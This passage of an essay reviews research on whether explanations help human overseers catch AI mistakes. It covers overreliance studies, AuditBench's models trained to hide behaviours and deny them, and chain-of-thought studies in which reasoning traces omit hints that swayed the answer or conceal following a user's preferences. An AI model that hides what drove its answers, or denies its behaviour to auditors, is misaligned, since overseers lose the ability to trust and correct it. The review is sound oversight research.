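The two tasks differ in at least four ways that could affect how well an explanation works:

| | Student | Overseer | Cognitive load theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Can usually go back over the material | Has forty files and a deadline | Good presentation should matter more |
| Repetition | Practises a topic and moves on | Sees the same kind of file for years | Load should fall, and help should become redundant |
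| Rarity of errors | Can assume the material is right | Is looking for the few outputs that are wrong | No prediction |
| Cost of checking | Is supposed to make the effort | Can accept the output without any effort | Predicts how demanding a check is, not whether she will make it |

The prediction about time comes from classroom research, in which good design helped most when students couldn't control the pace. The prediction about repetition follows from the account of expertise, but the theory doesn't predict how often an auditor used to ordinary refusals will miss an unusual one.

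Experiments on AI explanations rarely reproduce the third difference, the rarity of errors, because researchers can't wait for uncommon mistakes to occur. Half of the solutions that Schröppel's participants checked were wrong. An auditor who found that half of the bank's refusals were faulty would soon stop trusting any of them.

### Predicting the model and missing its mistake

An early set of experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), tested whether people who understand a model better also notice more of its mistakes. In these experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor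 area) or eight, and people saw either how much it added for each feature or only the predicted price.

For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict (a test of forward simulation), saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. Those who could see inside the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately.

The model also had a flaw that people who could see its workings might have spotted. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, even if the apartment had few bedrooms. One of the last apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price. The estimates of people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than those of people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices. On a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom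 and two bathrooms, people with no model made better estimates than people with one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people missed the odd combination of rooms because the numbers overwhelmed them. In their fourth experiment, they added a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and people who saw the model's workings were then at essentially no disadvantage. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people who saw them in the first two experiments. The third experiment also mixed the odd apartments in with the others instead of leaving them until last, which may have helped.

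Cognitive load theory can accommodate these results. The numbers are essential for someone learning to predict the model, but they are extra material that takes up working memory for someone trying to spot an unusual apartment. The same display can therefore impose little extraneous load in one task and a lot in the other. This does not justify the premise, however, because a designer who tests a display only by asking people to predict the model could choose one that makes them worse at catching the model's errors.

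A schema of apartments, rather than of the model, could still help. An estate agent would probably have noticed the three bathrooms because she knows what apartments are usually like. The participants were laypeople, so the experiments don't show how someone with that knowledge would have done.

### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the fourth difference, the effort of checking. They argue that people weigh this effort against what they would gain by checking an AI's answer. They point out that in many earlier studies where explanations did not reduce overreliance, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task without help, so people had little reason to check.

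In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. They could check its answer by following the route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across and took a lot of effort to solve alone, but not in small or medium-sized ones. The researchers had expected an effect in medium-sized mazes too, so their account predicts the direction of the effect better than the point at which it begins. In later studies, explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and people relied on wrong advice less when a correct answer paid more.

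Easier explanations produced the result that a designer applying cognitive load theory would hope for, but the participants didn't need a schema of how the AI solved mazes. They only had to see whether a line crossed a wall, and could then forget it. An explanation can therefore improve oversight without teaching people anything lasting about the system.

The auditor's chart has nothing comparable to a wall. She can add up the rows to confirm that the deductions come to 48, but that doesn't show her that the missed payments belong to someone else. A link from the missed-payments row to the entry in the credit file, with the name and dates of residence, would make this error easy to find, though it would do little to help her understand the model.

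Even a quick check may not seem worth making if errors are rare. Suppose a new display cuts the time to check a file from three minutes to one, and every check catches any error in the file. If one file in five is wrong, as in the mazes, the auditor will find an error about every 5 minutes instead of every 15. If one in 200 is wrong, she will find one about every 3 hours and 20 minutes instead of every 10 hours. The display saves the same proportion of her time in both cases, but in the second she may go a whole morning without finding anything. Whether she keeps checking will depend on what the bank pays her to do and what a missed error costs.

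### Neurosurgeons and a highlighted scan

Professionals with much more at stake than maze solvers don't always benefit from explanations either. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, most still in training, to judge whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was of the most aggressive grade. The surgeons judged each scan first unaided, then after seeing an AI's answer, and finally after seeing a colour map of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The researchers had compared 16 methods of producing such maps and chosen the one most faithful to the model.

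Jin and colleagues report how often the doctors agreed with the AI at each stage, which makes it possible to separate the cases in which it was wrong:

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the map too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Doctor wrong when the AI was right (of 670 judgments) | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| Doctor wrong when the AI was wrong (of 89 judgments) | 39 | 47 | 46 |

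The AI's answer improved doctors' accuracy because it corrected them more often than it misled them. After seeing the map, doctors revised only 13 of 759 judgments, nine correctly and four incorrectly, and the gain in accuracy was not significant. They still accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers. With or without the map, they were no more accurate on average than the AI alone, which got 88.0% right.

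Jin and colleagues think the map failed because it showed which areas the AI had used without giving reasons that a doctor could evaluate. Someone can check the answer to a maze by following the highlighted route, but a doctor can agree that the AI used the right area and still not know whether it graded the tumour correctly.

About two-thirds of the doctors asked for an explanation in fewer than 30% of cases, and doctors were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the AI. This saves effort, but doctors can miss mistakes they share with the AI. In 39 of the 89 judgments in which the AI was wrong, the doctor had already made the same mistake alone.

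### Later tests with clinicians

Later studies have had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, a significant gain. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. An overall average can't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's mistakes or followed it more often when it was right.

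Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The results look good until the question is safety:

| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive | Negative | Mixed or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 33 | 25 | 2 | 6 |
| Quality of decisions | 34 | 23 | 1 | 10 |
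| Resistance to wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The middle row is probably too favourable. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeon study as one of the positive results because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but most of that rise came before the doctors saw any explanation.

The last row matters most for oversight and has the least evidence behind it. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time, even on cases the researchers had deliberately chosen because it got them wrong. In the other, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. The review also describes an experiment but leaves it out of its counts because people, not an AI, designed the explanations. Across 2,760 decisions by 92 radiologists, heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions.

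Both positive studies used designs that made clinicians compare possibilities. One showed them evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of highlighting parts of the image. These designs require more effort from the reader than a heatmap does, as do designs that make people think before they see advice. The idea is promising but not established, because the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

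### How much an explanation could help

An explanation may make no difference because it is bad or because no explanation could have improved the decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to distinguish these cases. It treats an explanation as information for a particular decision and compares people with an ideal reader who draws every conclusion the available information supports.

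Suppose the auditor has to label each refusal sound or faulty, and 20 in 100 are faulty. The other figures here are also invented:

| | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Calling every refusal sound | 80% |
| Auditor without the explanation | 85% |
| Auditor with the explanation | 87% |
| Ideal reader who sees only the auditor's unaided labels | 88% |
| Ideal reader who sees the whole file | 95% |

Guo and colleagues calculate three values from figures like these:

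theoretic value = 95 − 80 = 15 points

human-complementary value = 95 − 88 = 7 points

behavioural value = 87 − 85 = 2 points

The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the file well. The human-complementary value is how much useful information the file contains beyond what the auditor's own labels reflect. The behavioural value is how much the auditor actually gained from the explanation. If the first two values had been close to zero, the bank would not have needed to test the explanation. Here both are much larger than the behavioural value, so the auditor could still gain much more from the file.

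Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated from the file and the model's output can't help the ideal reader, who could have worked out the same things alone. Such explanations can help people only because people fall short of that ideal. Limited working memory is one reason they do, but the method measures the shortfall without identifying its cause, so an overloaded auditor and one who isn't trying could have the same score.

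The researchers applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. An explanation can evidently improve decisions without conveying much about the AI. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations hardly helped. The method would have predicted this, because the explanations contained little that people's own judgments had missed.

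Guo and colleagues then tried an audit of model internals, which is closer to the auditor's second duty. They trained one model on data with toxic comments and another on data without them. The task was to tell from a model's internal features whether it had been trained on the toxic comments. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people may recognise, supplied one to five features per case.

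For the ideal reader, the value of the explanation levelled off at three features. The actual decisions were made by Qwen3-14B, a language model that the researchers used in place of a person. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model was not extracting all the available information.

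This is weak evidence about human auditors. Under cognitive load theory, three features would be better than five for a person, since the other two add reading and almost no information. Qwen3-14B did better with five. A person might too, or might do worse, and testing a language model can't show which because it doesn't share the limits of human working memory.

### An AI agent as the auditor

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditor with an AI agent. They trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country, and not to admit it when asked. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

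The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used another AI to write many different openings for the model to continue and gave the agent all the results. Tools for looking inside the models were less effective. Some helped with models that were easier to audit, but displays of internal features from sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

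Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. The agent might hardly use the tool, might be unable to separate useful results from noise, or might see the right evidence and not work out what it meant. Human auditors could fail in the same ways, in which case showing that a display contains the answer won't show that an auditor will find it.

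An experiment without people can't show how often people would fail or whether a better layout would help. The agent doesn't tire or worry about a deadline as an employee does. All 56 models also had a hidden behaviour, whereas a human auditor would have to recognise when there was nothing to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results in such tests can vary a lot with how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether those results carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

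### People and model internals

The studies with people are small and test narrower tasks. Kaur's data scientists came closest to an audit. They looked for problems planted in a data set and found fewer than half. The students who used ELIA answered questions about a language model's internal features but did not look for faults. Eidt and Feldhus say that researchers still need to study longer-term use in professional settings.

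*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) reports a test of whether people can apply descriptions of the objectives that a model's training has rewarded. Fifteen online workers read such descriptions, with scoring instructions and examples, and scored a model's responses against them. Across 400 judgments, their scores had a correlation of 0.497 with an AI judge's scores. The workers could evidently apply the descriptions to some extent, but they often disagreed with the AI judge, and agreeing with it would not show that they could find a fault. The researchers left out one kind of material, which they call trajectories, because of the cognitive load it would have placed on the workers, but an auditor responsible for the model might not be able to leave it out.

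## Explanations that are false

The sixth premise is that the explanation is true of the system, which classroom researchers can usually take for granted. An overseer who learns a false explanation forms a mistaken belief about the system, and measuring the quantities in cognitive load theory would not expose the mistake.

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the system's output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that people find the explanations language models give for their own answers convincing, although it is unclear whether those explanations describe what the models do. Better presentation can make an explanation more convincing but not more faithful.

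### An easy rule that the model doesn't follow

Suppose the bank has a language model write a short explanation of each score. One version describes the real rule, a joint penalty of 21 points for income, debts and time in the job. Another describes a separate 7-point penalty for each of the three, which is how the auditor misread the chart. The second version is false, but the auditor would find it easier to follow.

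| | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Elements to hold in mind together | 9 | 3 |
| Extraneous load | Low | Low |
| Building a schema | Harder | Easier |
| Score she predicts if he clears his debts | 73 | 59 |
| Actual score if he clears his debts | 73 | 73 |

The false explanation does at least as well as the true one on the theory's measures. It has a lower intrinsic load because it leaves out the interaction. A designer who tried both and kept the one with the lower effort ratings would choose the false one. The auditor's confidence would probably rise too, since people often take ease as a sign of understanding.

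A defender of the theory could reply that learners are meant to learn the model's real rule, so a false explanation teaches them something else. That is correct, but a designer could apply this point only by checking the explanation against the model, and the theory includes no method for doing that.

*Don't Be Fooled* (2025) gives some evidence that people learn false rules in this way. In an experiment with 160 people, an AI's correct advice came with incorrect explanations. Participants inferred flawed ways of reasoning from the explanations and afterwards knew less about how to do the task. They were learning a task, not studying the AI, but an auditor could learn a false account of a lending model in the same way.

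### Which sentences did the model use?

Even a faithful text doesn't help an overseer who misreads it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. The study used 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B correctly solved 15 school arithmetic problems.

The researchers established the right answers by experiment. They chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, kept all the others and had the model write the target again. They also removed the randomness from the model's choice of words, so that any change had to come from the deletion. An earlier sentence c influences the target t if

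M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that two sentences differ in meaning. A second language model rated how similar the old and new targets were out of 10. Levy and colleagues counted scores of 2 or less as different and scores of 8 or more as the same, and dropped the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again.

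Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question showed the trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which had changed the target when the researchers deleted it. As a hint, participants saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote instead. They averaged 52 seconds per question and could earn a bonus for a high score.

On average, participants got 29.0% right, when guessing would have given 25%. With 80 people, the difference is too large to be chance, but it has no practical use. The best participant got 48%. People with a scientific background did no better than others, and neither did people who had seen reasoning traces before. Taking longer over a question didn't help.

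Agreement among participants did not reliably indicate the right answer either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer. These majority answers were right 42% of the time according to the paper's abstract, and 40% according to its results section, which would be 10 out of 25. Someone guessing at random would get at least 10 right about one time in fourteen.

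People scored much better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on traces from Qwen3-32B (20.9%), where they did worse than guessing. There were only about 25 questions for each model, so the choice of questions may explain part of the gap. But the Qwen traces seem to have drawn people towards the wrong sentences.

In one question, for example, the problem says that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the model multiplies 4 by 20 in the target sentence. Most people chose an earlier sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many, when the one that mattered was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Their choice was logical, but deleting the sentence they chose made no difference, presumably because the trace repeats the fact just before the target.

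Other questions have less to do with reasoning. In one, the influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and without it the model made a different remark next. A reader could miss that influence and still follow the arithmetic. So the experiment shows that people can't tell what led a model to write a particular sentence, but it doesn't show that they would miss a mistake. It also didn't test which sentences affected the final answer, which matters more to an auditor.

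Participants also rated how well they expected to do, on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had almost no relation to their scores (a correlation of −0.087, p = 0.44). This is weak evidence against the third premise, that confidence rises only with understanding, because participants differed little in skill. If everyone had had the same 29% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would have spread the scores by about 6 points, and the actual spread was 8.6. A five-point rating also can't show how overconfident people were.

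Overload probably did not cause these results. The problems were easy for educated adults, the sentences were short, and participants had as much time as they wanted. Even with a clearer layout, participants could not have learned what the researchers learned by deleting sentences.

### How often traces leave out what mattered

Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by adding something to the prompt that may sway the model's answer, then checking whether the trace mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. The trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases and left it out in the rest, even though it had changed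 the answer.

The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Across types of hint, it ranged from 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before, to 79.4%, when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

These figures depend heavily on how researchers classify the traces. A second method gave 82.6% for the same cases, and for one model the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. Yanda Chen and colleagues had earlier reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with Young's 74.8%. Young suggests that his more explicit hints may explain some of the difference.

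Oversight also depends on whether the overseer can read the full trace. Many products show users the final answer but not the full trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which also tested 12 open-weight models, found that models mentioned the hint in the trace but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of the influenced cases, and in neither place in 11.8%.

Influences on a bank's model would more often come from documents than from direct hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models signs of what a user would prefer to hear, such as evidence of the user's political views. Some models' reasoning traces usually recorded the decision to follow the preference, while others' rarely did. For all 15, traces recorded it less often when the signs came through a tool, such as in retrieved emails, than when the same text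 was in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material. A bank's model would receive an applicant's file in much the same way, as raw material retrieved through a tool.

Traces can be unfaithful without any planted influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether an Indian river is south of an Argentine salt flat, one model answered no, with the explanation that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, with the explanation that the two places are too far apart to compare. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so someone who reads only one has no reason to suspect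 it. Systematic contradictions of this sort appeared in 0.04% to 13.5% of pairs, depending on the model, and were generally less common in models trained to reason at length.

Reasoning traces can also mislead by continuing after the model has internally settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined the internal activity of nine open-weight models and found that this happened often. A reader would naturally mistake the later steps for reasons behind the answer.

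The best evidence in favour of such explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case, so they had five language models predict the behaviour of 18 others, with and without the others' explanations. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers.

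Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. The principle is very simple, but anyone who applied it to the second case would have predicted the wrong choice.

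The auditor can't use these rates to work out the chance that the trace on her screen is false. Young counted only answers that a hint had changed, Arcuschin and colleagues counted pairs of questions, and Mayne and colleagues counted failed predictions by other AI models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a language model can give different answers and explanations when given the same prompt twice, so a single run is weak evidence. She probably can't look up a figure for the bank's model either, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

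### The white box paradox

A false explanation and a wrong decision are separate problems. When the bank refuses an applicant because of a previous tenant's missed payments, a chart showing a 17-point deduction for missed payments is faithful, but the refusal is wrong. Researchers call it the "white box paradox" when a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes people trust the advice, even though opening up the system was supposed to protect them from its mistakes.

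In *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022), 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 heart traces with help from a simulated AI whose diagnoses were right 70% of the time. A cardiologist wrote the explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not quite relevant. The doctors rated the wrong explanations only slightly lower than the right ones, and the difference was not significant. Those who thought better of the explanations also trusted such systems more at the end (a correlation of 0.71). But every doctor saw explanations, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations added.

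In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians agreed with 86% of an AI's predictions. Half of the predictions were wrong, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. The SHAP charts reproduced the model's prediction in all 50 cases, so the clinicians weren't misled by charts that disagreed with the model. But the study again had no group without explanations, and "wrong" meant only that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic.

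*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paradox would predict that explanations make people worse at catching mistakes. These results don't clearly show that, but they also give no sign that explanations helped people catch mistakes.

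Reasoning traces can mislead people in the same way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. The share was 41.9% for people who saw reasoning traces and 43.6% for those who saw summaries. It was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer. These percentages are useful mainly for comparing formats, since they also rise when the AI makes more mistakes.

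People seem especially bad at noticing what a trace leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, and that they tended to accept reasoning with missing steps. The unfaithful traces in Young's experiment had this flaw, because they did not mention the hint.

### When a bad explanation gives the error away

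An explanation of a wrong prediction sometimes helps people reject the prediction. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) asked 4,302 online workers to judge whether a sentence from a radiology report described something normal or abnormal. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw the words the prediction was based on. For "The external canal is clear, and the tympanic membrane is normal", those words were "normal" and "clear".

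The researchers compared the majority verdict of three workers with an expert's judgment. They were most interested in sentences that workers without help had got wrong:

| Sentences that workers without help got wrong | Correct with the prediction | Correct with the explanation too |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76.4% | 88.9% |
| AI wrong | 25% | 50% |

The result in the second row conflicts with the white box paradox. Workers often reached the right answer when the AI's reasons looked irrelevant, for example when the AI labeled a sentence abnormal because of the words "left" and "canal".

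The doubling is less impressive than it sounds. There were only two possible answers, so people would get 50% if the explanation made them distrust the AI and toss a coin. The researchers also didn't see anyone change their mind, because the unaided judgments came from other people. The two rows together cover only 184 verdicts, and the AI was probably right in most of them, so the second row is based on few cases. The paper is also inconsistent about when explanations helped. Its abstract says they helped more when the AI was confident, but its regression table shows a significant benefit only when the AI was less confident.

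Still, the experiment suggests that an explanation can expose a mistake only if it shows what the model relied on and people can judge that for themselves. The highlighted words showed this because they came from the model itself, whereas the cardiologist's explanations came from someone who knew how to make a diagnosis sound reasonable. The workers could also judge the highlighted words, because anyone who reads English can see that "left" doesn't mean that something is abnormal.

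Neither condition is enough on its own. The people estimating apartment prices could see exactly how the model worked, but they lacked an estate agent's sense of what was odd. Readers who have enough knowledge may not use it. In *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people judged health claims with an AI's advice. Advice with a bad explanation changed their beliefs as much as advice with no explanation, so the bad explanations apparently didn't make them more wary.

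This is a problem for designers who follow cognitive load theory's advice to remove irrelevant details. Suppose the loan chart has a sixth row that deducts 2 points because the applicant applied on a Tuesday. The day has nothing to do with whether he can repay a loan, so a designer might cut the row to make the chart tidier. For the auditor, it may be the most useful row on the chart, because it shows that the model has learned something absurd. A language model asked to explain the refusal in plain English might also leave it out, which would make the explanation easier to read and more convincing.

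### Lessons that contain mistakes

A defender of the theory could object that education researchers do study false material. In some experiments, students work through erroneous examples, which are solutions that contain a mistake. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers that compared such examples with correct ones or with ordinary problem solving. Students learned slightly more from the erroneous examples, by 0.136 standard deviations, which means the average student who studied them would outscore about 55% of the students in the comparison groups.

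The benefit was larger when students had to explain the errors or received an explanation of them. Either way, students are told that there is an error, which is normal in such lessons. *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, by Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues, describes erroneous examples as containing errors that students are asked to correct. *Wrong answers, right learning*, UMPI's guide for university teachers, recommends prompts such as "Why is this step wrong?"

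The auditor gets no such prompt. She doesn't know which explanations are false, and most of them may be true. If she accepts a false one, no teacher corrects her afterwards, and Metcalfe (2024) notes that without feedback an error is likely to persist. The research on erroneous examples therefore shows that people can learn from mistakes that someone points out to them, but it provides little evidence about people who take a false explanation for a true one.

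A bank could make her position more like a student's. It could mix some explanations it knows to be false with the real ones, and tell her afterwards which false ones she missed. It could also let her test an explanation on the model. If she changed the applicant's debts to zero and ran the model again, the new score would show that the explanation was false.
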